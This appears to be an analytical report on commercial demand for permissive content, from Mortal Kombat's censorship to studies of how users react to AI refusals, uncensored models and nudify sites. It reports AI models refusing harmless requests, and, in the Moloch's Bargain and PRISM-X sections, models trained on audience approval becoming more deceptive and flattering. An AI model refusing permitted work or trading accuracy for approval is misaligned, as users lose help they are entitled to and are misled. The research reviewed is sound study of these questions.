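
The best evidence that permissiveness can be profitable comes from Mortal Kombat, a fighting game in which the winner of a match could tear out the loser's heart or spine. It was a hit in American arcades in 1992. The publisher Acclaim released it on 13 September 1993 for the two leading home consoles, the Sega Genesis and the Super Nintendo.

Acclaim released *Mortal Kombat* on Nintendo and Sega consoles on the same day, but the two companies had different rules about violence. Nintendo approved the content of every game on its console and used a security chip to enforce its decisions. Its guidelines prohibited graphic deaths and excessive violence, so it made Acclaim remove the blood and the most gruesome killings. Sega allowed them in the Genesis version, which was censored until players entered a code. *How Mortal Kombat Changed Nintendo* (Rose, 2014)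 describes how word of the code spread.

At a Senate hearing that December, Howard Lincoln, then a senior vice president of Nintendo of America, said the company had known it would make more money by leaving the gore in. He added that thousands of young players had complained about the cuts. The Digital Antiquarian's *The Ratings Game, Part 2* (2021) has an edited transcript.

The size of the loss is uncertain, and published estimates of Sega's sales advantage range from 2 to 1 up to 5 to 1. The highest figure appears in *Prologue and Part 1* (Harris, 2019), an oral history that the games industry's ratings board commissioned. In it, Tom Kalinske, who ran Sega of America at the time, says, "I think we outsold the Nintendo version five-to-one." He was a competitor recalling events 26 years later, and he doesn't sound sure. Forsythe, in *How Mortal Kombat's Super Nintendo debut changed video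 games forever*, states the same ratio as fact but names no source.

The Los Angeles Times' *Gore in Store*, which appeared later that September, gives no sales ratio, but it reports that the Genesis version was outselling Nintendo's at one computer shop in Costa Mesa, California. At a Toys "R" Us in nearby Tustin, several parents had returned the Genesis version because of the violence. Sega clearly won, since Nintendo's own executives conceded defeat. Lincoln told Harris, "We got our clocks cleaned!"

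The versions differed in other ways too. Forsythe quotes a MEL Magazine interview in which Jeff Peters, who directed the Super Nintendo version, said that it looked and played better and that customers had to choose between this and the gore. If Peters is right, Sega won with an inferior product, which would make the preference for gore stronger than the sales suggest. However, Forsythe also quotes a 1993 magazine review that preferred the Genesis controls.

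Most people also had to buy the version for the console they already owned. Someone who had only a Super Nintendo could not get the blood without buying a second machine. Kalinske recalls that Sega had just about caught up with Nintendo by then, so a difference in console numbers probably does not explain most of a 5-to-1 ratio, though it could explain more of a 2-to-1 ratio.

#### What happened when Nintendo gave way

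Nintendo changed its guidelines on violence within a year and announced the new policy at a trade show in the summer of 1994. Mortal Kombat II came out on the Super Nintendo that autumn with almost nothing removed. According to Rose, it sold 1.78 million copies on the Genesis and 1.51 million on the Super Nintendo, a ratio of about 1.2 to 1.

Sales of the sequel allow a rough estimate of the restriction's effect. The two versions sold 3.29 million copies in total. If Sega had again outsold Nintendo by 5 to 1, Nintendo's share would have been about 550,000 copies, and at 2 to 1 it would have been about 1.1 million. By allowing the gore, Nintendo may have gained between 400,000 and 1 million sales of this one game, and it collected a royalty on each. The estimate assumes that nothing else changed between the two games, which is unlikely, and that a censored version would have left total sales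 the same. But the gap narrowed sharply after Nintendo dropped the restriction, which is better evidence of the restriction's effect than the 5-to-1 figure alone.

Nintendo had hoped that parents would reward its caution. According to Kotaku Australia, Lincoln later said that the company instead received a huge amount of criticism, some of it from parents who objected to it acting as a censor. Nintendo relaxed the restriction that had visibly cost it sales but kept others that had not. Rose notes that it continued to tone down sexual and religious content in North America.

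#### The Senate hearings and the ratings board

Sega's approach caused political trouble for the whole industry. Arthur Pober, who then ran a children's advertising watchdog, tells Harris he had warned Sega and Nintendo that politicians were looking at them and that they should agree on a rating system. Sega set up its own in June 1993. Nintendo refused to join anything Sega had created, even after Kalinske appealed to it personally that autumn.

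Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herbert Kohl held their hearing on 9 December. That morning, a coalition of more than 100 companies announced that it would develop a voluntary rating system to head off a compulsory federal one, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Video Game Executives Aren’t Kidding Around With Ratings System* (1993). *Coalition To Develop Rating System for Video Games* (Walsh, 1993) describes how Nintendo and Sega broke this show of unity the same day by attacking each other's games in front of the senators.

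Much of the argument was about who played the games. Bill White of Sega testified that the average Genesis user was almost 19 and that fewer than 30% were under 13. White argued that adults could decide for themselves what to play. Lincoln replied that the market still consisted mainly of children, and that a child could walk into a Toys "R" Us and buy Night Trap, a Sega game about vampires attacking young women, without anyone objecting. Neither company could guarantee that children would not see games meant for adults.

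Nintendo came out of the hearing with the better reputation. Lieberman called it "a damn sight better than the competition." Nintendo earned some of this credit without giving anything up. Lincoln promised that Night Trap would never appear on a Nintendo system, but The Digital Antiquarian points out that the game could not have run on one anyway, because it needed a CD drive and Nintendo did not sell one. A week after the hearing, Toys "R" Us stopped selling Night Trap, so Sega's permissiveness lost it a major retailer for that game.

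The senators held further hearings in March and July 1994, according to the catalogue record of the U.S. Senate's *Rating video games*. Later that year the industry launched the Entertainment Software Rating Board, which assigns age ratings to games. Lincoln had told the senators that ratings alone might lead to "an open season on more violent games." About six months later, when a common rating system was on the way, Nintendo itself relaxed its rules on violence.

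The ratings also helped to separate adults' demand for violent games from children's. Nintendo's ban was meant to protect children, but it also meant refusing a 25-year-old who wanted a bloody game, which was a lawful request. This is similar to an over-refusal by an AI model. With an age rating on the box, Nintendo could sell to adults and leave parents and shops to stop children, although many shops did this badly.

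#### The consoles overall

Sega's success with Mortal Kombat did not make it the leader in console sales. The Super Nintendo eventually sold about 49 million units worldwide, and the Genesis sold about 31 million. Sega stopped making home consoles in 2001. Its rise had also begun before the dispute. Kalinske tells Harris that Nintendo had held more than 90% of the market two years earlier and that Sega caught up after releasing Sonic the Hedgehog 2, a cartoon game without graphic violence.

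White's testimony suggests one reason a bloody game had so little effect on the final result. Fighting games of all kinds brought in 13% of Sega's game revenue in 1993, while action and adventure games brought in 40% and sports games 35%. Few buyers of those games would have cared about Nintendo's rules on gore.

### Applying the cases to AI

Sony had about as little control over Betamax as a developer has over an open-weight model. Sony refused to duplicate pornography itself, but customers could get the same films elsewhere. Betamax and VHS were therefore about equally permissive in practice, so their rivalry can't show whether customers prefer the more permissive of two products. Coopersmith's figures are more useful, and suggest that sexual content could bring paying customers to a new kind of AI product, such as companion chatbots, and then shrink as a share of the business when other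 uses develop.

The disc plants that turned away Digital Playground resemble a company that hosts AI models and refuses certain customers. Blu-ray could withstand those refusals because Hollywood's films were worth far more to the format than pornography. A developer with large business contracts may be in a similar position, but a small company that sells only role-play is not, because most of what it sells is content it would have to refuse.

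Nintendo is the closest match for a developer that runs its own model and can block individual outputs. Its experience shows that a company can lose many sales by restricting content that is the main attraction, and that it may then drop the rule. But the Genesis and the Super Nintendo each cost nearly $200 at their American launches, which discouraged Nintendo's customers from buying a second console for the bloodier version of Mortal Kombat. Chatbot users face no such cost, so more of them will probably try a permissive rival. On the other hand, a permissive chatbot may get only the requests that others refuse. A teenager who chose a Genesis for Mortal Kombat would go on to buy sports games for it, and Sega earned money on those as well.

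The harms are different too. A violent game shows every buyer the same fictional deaths, so a board can review it once and put a rating on the box. An AI system's answers depend on what each person asks, and a warning to the user does not protect the victim of a scam that the system helped write. People did not buy video recorders or consoles to get help with crimes. The sales of Mortal Kombat are evidence of demand for lawful entertainment that other people disapproved of, but not of how many customers a developer would gain by assisting criminals or armies.

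## Experiments on how people respond to refusals and restricted content

Experiments can isolate the effect of a restriction better than the Mortal Kombat case, where buyers had to weigh the gore against the price of a second console and the feel of the controls. Researchers can show people a refusal and an answer to the same request, or hide offensive content from some users and not others.

### Votes on refusals

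Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a request, read replies from two unnamed models, and vote for the better reply or declare a tie. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these contests, each limited to a single request.

Pasch identified refusals by labelling 3,500 replies by hand and training a small language model on them to sort the rest. In an ethical refusal, a model declines a request for reasons of safety, law or decency. In a technical refusal, it cites an inability, such as having no access to today's gold price. In a disclaimer, it mentions one of these concerns but attempts the task anyway, as when a model warned against gambling and then supplied a betting formula. On replies held back for testing, the small model's labels matched the hand labels 88% of the time.

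| Type of reply | Share of replies | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | n/a |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Many of the ties were probably contests in which both models refused. Models that refuse often might also be worse in other ways, so Pasch adjusted for which models were competing and for the length and relevance of their replies. An ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, compared with 21 for a technical refusal.

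Pasch suggests that people accept a limit on what a system can do but feel judged when it calls their request inappropriate. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), an analysis of 3,200 replies, finds that most models do give ethical reasons for refusing, which shifts the blame onto the user. Longer ethical refusals did better in the Arena, where an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a 9-point higher chance of winning.

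Some of the penalty for refusing is unrelated to forbidden content. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate 18 replies to factual questions. The replies included correct answers, invented ones and, for most participants, refusals. When the system explained a refusal, it cited missing or conflicting information. People liked the correct answers best, then the invented ones, then the refusals, even though they rated the invented answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Explanations made refusals more satisfying only when refusals were rare. If people prefer a wrong answer to none, a vote against a refusal doesn't show that the voter wanted something harmful.

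### Justified and mistaken refusals

Pasch also ran the refused requests through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags categories such as violence, hate and illegal activity. The tool did not flag 70% of them, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals of flagged requests won 11% of their contests and lost 43%, while refusals of unflagged requests won 7% and lost 55%.

Voters were somewhat more forgiving of refusals when the request was clearly harmful. Some of that difference may arise because two models are more likely to both refuse such a request, and a refusal has a better chance against another refusal than against an answer. Refusals won 15% of contests over illegal activity but only 5% of those over violent or sexual content, although the sexual category contained just 42 requests.

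In three-quarters of the contests that ethical refusals lost, the tool had not flagged the request as harmful. Some of those requests may still have been harmful in ways the tool doesn't cover, but a developer could win back many of these votes by refusing fewer harmless requests.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, varied the user's motive directly. They recruited 480 people in the United States and gave them neutrally worded requests with either a harmless or a malicious reason for asking. In one case the participant wanted classic jokes for a light-hearted coffee-table book. In the other, the participant wanted jokes that could be reworked to offend particular groups. Each request received one of five kinds of reply:

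- A direct refusal declined without elaboration.
- An explained refusal gave a reason.
- A redirection declined but offered information on a safer, related topic.
- A partial answer gave general information without usable details and did not openly refuse.
- A full answer supplied everything the participant had asked for.

Participants rated 3,840 replies on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the system again. Full answers scored best, whatever the motive, and direct refusals generally scored worst. Partial answers lowered the positive ratings less than half as much as direct refusals did. Motive had almost no effect by itself. In an analysis combining motive with type of reply, participants with a malicious motive reacted more negatively to justified refusals than participants with a harmless motive did to mistaken ones.

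Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that users penalise justified refusals at least as much as over-refusals, whereas Pasch's data suggest that they penalise justified refusals slightly less. Pasch's voters had written their own requests. Zheng and colleagues asked people to imagine a malicious motive but could not check that they kept it in mind, and the requests were mild enough to look innocent. Neither result suggests that users reward developers for justified refusals. A developer therefore can't use satisfaction scores to tell whether its refusals are mistaken, and training only on those scores would make its models refuse less often, whether or not the refusals were justified.

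Partial answers could keep some users without permitting a forbidden use, but they are deliberately vague, and users aren't told that anything is missing. A nurse who asked about dangerous doses might get general advice about reading the label and not realise that the system had withheld the figures. Zheng and colleagues found that nine leading models seldom gave partial answers to malicious requests. Reward models, the programs that score replies during training, often ranked partial answers below outright refusals.

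### From a vote to a purchase

A refusal makes a model much less likely to win a single contest, but refusals are rare. If 2.7% of replies are ethical refusals and each lowers the win rate by 37 points, abolishing them would raise the average model's win rate by about one percentage point. In the same data, an increase of one standard deviation in reply length was associated with an 8-point gain. Scale AI, which sells training data, runs a similar contest, and its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* also finds strong preferences for longer and more heavily formatted replies. A developer that wanted to climb these rankings would therefore gain more by making its model's replies longer than by ending ethical refusals. The one-point estimate is for an average user, and someone who often makes risky requests would notice refusals far more.

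Arena voters also pay nothing and do not know who made the models. They see the alternative answer beside the refusal, while a ChatGPT subscriber who gets a refusal may never find out that a rival would have helped. The subscriber has to consider price and switching costs as well. Neither a vote against one reply nor a survey complaint about censorship shows that anyone cancelled a subscription.

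In short tests, people can also favor qualities that they come to regret. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four unnamed models. Participants preferred the versions that the researchers had trained further on human preferences, but that training had also made the models more flattering and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. The researchers also asked participants the most they would pay for a weekly subscription. That is closer to a purchase than a vote is, but the question was hypothetical.

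Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model can refuse one person's request and answer an identical request from another. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this randomness as a natural experiment, comparing what users did next in records of real conversations. In one example, two users asked Vicuna-13b, an open-weight model, for the same violent gangster's speech. The user who was refused left, while the one who got an answer sent another message.

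Kireyev applied the method to 15 models in two public collections of conversations, using requests that OpenAI's moderation tool rated as at least slightly risky. Some models appeared in more than one sample, and 13 combinations of model and sample had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of these, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

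Users whom the model Koala-13b refused were 21 percentage points less likely to continue than users it answered. Among users with similar requests, the gap was only 3 points, which could have been due to chance. People who make risky requests tend to leave early whatever the reply, so a developer that looked only at its raw figures could greatly overestimate how many users it loses by refusing.

Refusals by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, lowered scores by 7.6 points in a sample of general traffic but by 2.9 points in a sample chosen to contain more risky requests. People who make riskier requests may expect refusals and be less put off by them, although the two samples differ in other ways. In one sample of GPT-3.5 conversations, 78% of the non-blank messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. A further message can therefore indicate frustration or determination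 rather than satisfaction.

These data are better than votes because they record what people did when they wanted something from a chatbot. But each record covers only one conversation, and someone who leaves after a refusal may return the next day and keep their subscription. The conversations also come from research-related websites that attract enthusiasts and testers, and Kireyev warns against applying the numbers to consumer products.

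Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, estimate market shares by fitting a model of user choice to votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Proprietary models gave better answers and had larger shares, but they refused more often, which allowed weaker open-source models to compete for risky requests. Requiring every developer to refuse the same things could therefore concentrate the market further in favour of proprietary models. The result fits the idea that a permissive product can survive in a niche without taking over the market. But the estimated shares are based on votes between free replies, so they don't account for prices, habits or the effort of switching.

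### Hiding toxic posts on social media

The best experiment on behaviour over weeks comes from social media. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, to install a desktop browser extension. The extension recorded two weeks of normal use, then hid toxic posts, comments and replies on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group for six weeks. Participants got no notice when the hiding began.

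A program estimated the share of readers who would call each piece of text toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. The extension hid all text with an estimated share above 0.3. This removed 7% of the text the group would otherwise have seen, and the average toxicity of what remained was 73% lower than in the comparison group.

People in the treated group spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook (down 9%). They saw 2.3 fewer advertisements a day there (down 27%) and 0.5 fewer on Twitter (down 6%). At the 2022 price of $6.72 per thousand advertisements, Facebook lost about 1.5 cents per user per day. The group spent 1.8 more minutes a day on related websites, mainly other social media such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. The toxicity of the group's own posts and comments fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

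The shift to other websites matters most for competition, because a platform that removes toxic material when its rivals don't may lose some of its users' time to them. In the paper's latest abstract, revised in May 2026, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues still conclude that platforms face a trade-off between reducing toxicity and keeping people engaged.

People may look at toxic posts without being glad to have seen them. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 participants, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, although this earned them nothing. Yet there were signs that participants wanted more money to read hateful posts again than to read similar neutral ones. There was no such difference for profane posts, which participants found more entertaining than the clean versions. A platform funded by advertising earns money even from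 clicks that users regret, but a subscription service doesn't.

Liu and colleagues' model of moderation assumes that unpleasant posts drive people away from a platform, but the browser experiment suggests that these posts may keep existing users there longer. An earlier paper by Rafael Jiménez Durán, who also worked on the browser experiment, points the other way. According to its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The economics of Twitter moderation* (2022), reporting hateful posts to Twitter didn't make the people who wrote them less active, but the people they had attacked became more active. Jiménez Durán concludes that moderation slightly increases advertising revenue. Both results can be true, since bystanders may enjoy watching hostile exchanges that the people under attack want to escape.

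A much larger experiment is harder to interpret. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) studied 8 million users of an Indian video platform similar to TikTok and replaced the treated users' personalised feeds with randomly chosen posts. Their exposure to toxic posts fell by 27%, and their use of the platform fell by 35%. But a random feed also shows people less of the other content they like, such as cookery, cricket or music, so the reduction in toxic posts may explain very little of the drop in use.

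No participant in these experiments was refused toxic content they had asked for. Like Liu and colleagues' model, the results apply better to public feeds than to private chats.

### Moloch's Bargain

A developer could also loosen its standards unintentionally, by training a model on whatever wins customers. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The title refers to an essay in which the god Moloch stands for competition that leaves everyone worse off. The experiment had five steps.

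1. A model received a real product description, a political candidate's biography or a news article. It wrote two competing sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts about it, under instructions to stay truthful.
2. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 people with different personalities. Each "person" commented on the two texts and chose one.
3. El and Zou trained the first model to produce more texts like the ones the majority chose. In a second version of the training, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.
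4. The trained model competed against its untrained self on new products, candidates and articles. A tie would be a win rate of 50%.
5. A larger model, GPT-4o, checked the texts for false or harmful content.

The table gives the results for text feedback, which on average produced slightly larger gains than the simpler training.

| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained version | False content before training | False content after training |
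|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. In another, it changed the reported death toll of a bombing in Pakistan from at least 78 to 80. The share of Qwen's campaign statements with populist rhetoric, such as a warning about the radical left's assault on the Constitution, rose from 26.7% to 29.9%. Social media posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour also became slightly more common with both models.

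The percentages in the abstract sound more alarming than these figures. Its 188.6% rise in disinformation is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of social media posts. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from versions of Llama trained in different ways. Llama's social media posts became more accurate while winning more readers, so success didn't always come with more false content.

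The experiment doesn't show that the falsehoods won the contests. GPT-4o found false claims in only 2.6% of the sales pitches Llama wrote after training. If those pitches had won every vote, they would have raised the win rate only about 1.3 points above a tie, but the actual gain was 5.9 points. Unless GPT-4o missed a great many false claims, most of the gain must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. A developer might be able to filter out the falsehoods and keep most of the gain, though El and Zou did not try this. Their result is better evidence that competitive training can reduce accuracy as a side effect than that customers reward lies.

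El and Zou checked one result with real people. Participants compared pitches from the trained and untrained versions of Llama and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, almost exactly the rate in the simulation. But the participants only said what they would buy. A customer who pays for a silicone case and receives a plastic one can return it and leave an angry review, while the simulated customers could do neither.

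### What a simulated audience can miss

Simulated customers are cheap, so developers will be tempted to test both their rules and their sales pitches on them. Kirk and colleagues tested how well such simulations work by having GPT-4o play each of their 530 participants in a copy of the experiment. The simulated participants ranked the models in roughly the same order as the real ones, which fits El and Zou's check with human buyers. They were much worse at predicting each person's preferences. They also raised different topics, resembled each other more than real people do, and were influenced more by a reply's position on the screen.

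A market niche for permissive models depends on these differences between people. An audience of 20 similar personalities could easily leave out the few customers who badly want an uncensored model, even if it ranked the products correctly on average.

Simulated audiences are also biased toward ethical refusals. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) found that language models acting as judges rated ethical refusals much more favourably than human users did, but found no such gap for technical refusals. A developer that used simulated customers to measure how much its refusals annoyed people would therefore underestimate the annoyance, and might be surprised when real customers tried a less restrictive rival.

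## How many people choose permissive models, from surveys and usage records

Surveys and usage records give a rough idea of how many customers would pick a product because it is permissive. Sexual role-play probably makes up a few per cent of the use of general-purpose text models. Complaints about over-refusals are common, at least among enthusiasts. Criminals want permissive models, but most of them probably pay the developer little or nothing.

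### A survey of chatbot users

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 people in late 2025 about seven chatbots, recruiting mainly through Reddit forums on AI and technology and through professional networks. Participants listed the chatbots they had used in the past six months. For each one, they rated from 1 to 5 how satisfied they were and how much each of nine reasons, such as speed, value for money or content policy, had mattered to their choice. The ratings come from the second of two waves, which had 237 participants, many of whom did not finish.

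| Chatbot | People who rated it | Satisfaction | Highest-rated reason for choosing it | On an individual paid plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 45 | 3.80 | Suits work tasks (3.84) | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 139 | 3.78 | Interface design (4.06) | 39% |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 3.78 | Word of mouth (4.02) | 2% |
| Grok | 26 | 3.50 | Content policy (3.69) | 15% |

Grok was the only chatbot that people chose mainly for its content policy, but its users rated that reason lower than users of the other three chatbots rated their main reasons. Only 26 people rated it, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 3.2 to 4.2. The question also asked about agreement with the chatbot's approach to censorship and content, so someone who likes Grok's politics could give a high score without wanting anything that other chatbots refuse.

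Awan and colleagues conclude that a permissive policy isn't enough to make users happy. The satisfaction gap between Grok and Claude could easily be due to chance, so the survey doesn't show that Grok's users are less satisfied, but it makes a large advantage for Grok unlikely. Few of Grok's users paid for it (four of 27 had an individual plan), though this sample is also tiny.

Participants also described what frustrated them most about chatbots. Of 170 answers, 26 (15.3%) were about censorship, mostly by ChatGPT and Claude, and 38 (22.4%) were about invented facts. The examples under censorship were over-refusals and blocked creative writing, so many of these people would presumably be content with a chatbot that made fewer mistaken refusals. The answers don't establish whether the requests were harmless, because only the people who were refused described them.

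Awan and colleagues describe a direct trade-off in which models with tighter filters fabricate less but refuse more. This is doubtful for most of the content at issue, because a developer can train a model to stop making up citations without also making it refuse to write a violent short story.

Of the 170 active users with complete answers, 82.4% used at least two chatbots and 52.9% used at least three. This supports the earlier point that people can add a permissive chatbot without giving up a strict one. However, six of Grok's users had switched to it from another main chatbot, five of them from ChatGPT.

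These percentages shouldn't be applied to the general public. Four-fifths of the participants used AI daily, and half were software developers or students. People who discuss AI on Reddit are probably more likely than most to try several chatbots and test their limits. The survey had a question about why people chose a chatbot but none about why they avoided one, so it can't show how many customers a permissive policy drives away. It didn't cover companion services or uncensored models.

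### Role-play on OpenRouter

Usage records are less prone to these problems. The largest public set comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers use hundreds of models from different developers through one account. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens (pieces of text usually a little shorter than a word) of its traffic. Most of the team worked for OpenRouter and the others for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm. OpenRouter has a commercial interest in one of the study's conclusions, that no single model serves every purpose.

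Open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens by late 2025, and role-play made up about 52% of those tokens. Role-play here means any interactive fiction, including fantasy games and conversations with invented characters. Across open and proprietary models together, nearly 60% of role-play tokens were labeled "roleplaying games" and 15.4% were labeled "adult".

These figures allow a rough estimate of sexual use:

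1. A third of all tokens went to open-weight models, and 52% of those were role-play, so open-weight role-play was about 17% of the total.
2. Open-weight models handled about 58% of role-play at the time. Role-play on all models was therefore about 30% of the total.
3. If 15.4% of that was adult, then adult role-play made up about 4.6% of all the text that passed through OpenRouter.

The true figure could be higher. OpenRouter's classifier reads only the first 1,000 characters of a request, which in role-play often describe the characters and setting, so a story that turns sexual later would probably be counted as a game. On the other hand, Aubakirova and colleagues leave requests that fit no category out of most of their analyses, which makes every other category look bigger. The labels also come from a sample of about 0.25% of requests, all from customers who accepted a discount in return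 for sharing data. People who write erotica may be less willing to do that.

Token counts are also a poor measure of the number of users. A chatbot usually has to process the whole conversation again before each reply, so long conversations use many tokens. If each message and its reply add 200 tokens, a conversation has used about a million tokens in total by the hundredth exchange, as many as 5,000 separate questions and answers of the same length. A few devoted role-players could therefore account for much of the traffic.

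#### Permissiveness or price

Proprietary models' share of role-play on OpenRouter fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% by late that year. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that users prefer open-weight models partly because content filters restrict those models less. But they didn't see the conversations, so they couldn't check whether anyone had left a proprietary model after a refusal.

Price is another possible explanation. Role-play costs less per token than most other uses, and its conversations are long, so price matters. In a separate analysis, Aubakirova and colleagues put the median cost across types of use at $0.73 per million tokens. At that price, one conversation of 100 exchanges a day would cost about $22 a month, more than many people would pay for a subscription. A company that offers role-play has good reason to pick a cheap model even if an expensive one would write the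 same scenes.

Little of this role-play involved uncensored models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found only one among the 529 models on OpenRouter in October 2025. The rest of the open-weight traffic went to ordinary models with their developers' refusal training. Some of these are stricter than their proprietary rivals. For *The Safety Divide*, the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, tested models with requests for hateful or dangerous content. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b refused nearly all of them, more than the company's GPT-5 did. The share of open-weight models in OpenRouter's traffic therefore doesn't measure demand for permissiveness.

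### Downloads of uncensored models

People who download an uncensored model are more clearly choosing permissiveness. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for text models with words such as "uncensored" in their names or descriptions and found 8,608 repositories, the pages from which users download a model. Together they had 43.1 million recorded downloads by September 2025, compared with 38.4 million for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single ordinary model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

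So all the uncensored models together were only slightly more popular than one widely used small model. They made up less than 0.5% of the more than 2 million models on the site. The search terms included "roleplay", so some of the 8,608 may be ordinary models for games and fiction.

Download counts only roughly indicate how many people use a model. Hugging Face doesn't publish how many people are behind them, and a program that starts on a fresh rented computer each morning may download the same model 365 times in a year. A hobbyist may also try ten models and keep one. Downloads can undercount users too, because one download can supply a website with thousands of visitors, and Sokhansanj had no download figures for about a tenth of the repositories. The study also left out image generators, which matter a great deal for pornography, and models from other download sites.

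The number of uncensored models is an even weaker indicator of demand. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of these models' use in cybercrime, counted about 11,000, compared with Sokhansanj's 8,608. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 originals released between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies of uncensored models. Much of the apparent variety is repackaging, and 61% of the people or groups who made an original made only one.

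Developers can't see what people do with a downloaded model, so much of the evidence is anecdotal. The public radio station WYSU (2026) cites several people who said on X that they had used altered models to make pornography.

10a Labs looked for indirect evidence on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended an uncensored text model. General chatbots made up 37%, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing software made up 16% each. Only 92 applications, or 6%, were for sexual role-play or stories. An AI classifier, whose decisions no person checked, judged 25% of the applications to be explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware.

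The four-to-one ratio of malicious to sexual applications is poor evidence of how common each use is, because GitHub attracts programmers, who are more likely to build a hacking tool than a romantic chatbot, and companies that sell erotic chat have no reason to publish their code there. Many of the applications may have no users besides their creators. They averaged about seven "stars", GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, and the sexual ones averaged fewer than four.

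At least one company, Venice.ai, sells access to uncensored models, alongside mainstream ones such as Claude and Gemini. 10a Labs lists a price of $0.20 per million input tokens for one of the uncensored models, so a billion input tokens would bring Venice.ai $200. Even an enthusiastic group of users may not bring in much money at such prices, although subscriptions can earn more per person.

### Companion services and nudify sites

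Companion services sell conversation with an artificial friend or partner. Their total sales would overstate the demand for permissiveness, because many customers want company or a game, and some services ban explicit content. If their customers resembled OpenRouter's role-players, about 15% of the text would be sexual. The share of revenue that depends on sexual content could be much larger, because a customer who spends an hour talking about work and ten minutes on an erotic scene might cancel if the service removed erotic content. The share could also be smaller, because some customers may try the erotic option once and stay for the conversation.

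Nudify services, a different business, turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude image, often without that person's consent. Graphika, a social network analysis firm, estimated that 24 million people visited such sites in September 2023 (cited in Murphy, 2023, *‘Nudify’ apps that use AI to undress women in photos are soaring*). Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports more than 10 million visits to ten of the leading sites in October 2025, up 4% in six months.

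The two figures do not show that the market shrank, because one counts people and the other counts visits to a small selection of sites. Both exclude apps and bots within messaging services, and neither shows how many visitors paid. Advertising also brings in people who weren't looking for such a service. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found more than 25,000 ads for these tools on Meta's platforms in 2025.

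Revenue is harder to establish. Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* examines 85 sites and gives what Indicator believed was the first estimate of their combined revenue, which the headline puts in the millions. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* describes one service that claims to have generated $2.6 million for the partners who send it customers. Graphika could not verify this claim, and the service has a reason to exaggerate when recruiting more partners.

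A calculation with invented rates gives a similar scale. If the 10 million monthly visits came from 3.3 million people, and 2% of them spent $10 each, the ten sites would take in about $670,000 a month, or $8 million a year. That could support several small operators, who may pay little for the underlying model, but it would hardly justify the legal risk for a developer with billions of dollars in other sales.

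### The size of the permissive segment

OpenRouter's records are the best starting point for text models. About 5% of its traffic is labeled adult, and the sexual share would be about 15% if half of all role-play eventually turned sexual. The share of spending is probably smaller, since role-play is cheap per token. OpenRouter also attracts people who want an unusual choice of models. People whose employer provides their assistant are much less likely to write erotica with it.

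A reasonable guess is that sexual content accounts for between 1% and 10% of the use of text models across the whole market, and for a smaller share of the revenue. The share of people who use models for sexual content could be quite different. Existing products already permit some of this use, so a developer that loosened its rules would be competing for only part of it. Sexual content could make up a larger share of image generation, but the nudify figures cover only one part of that market.

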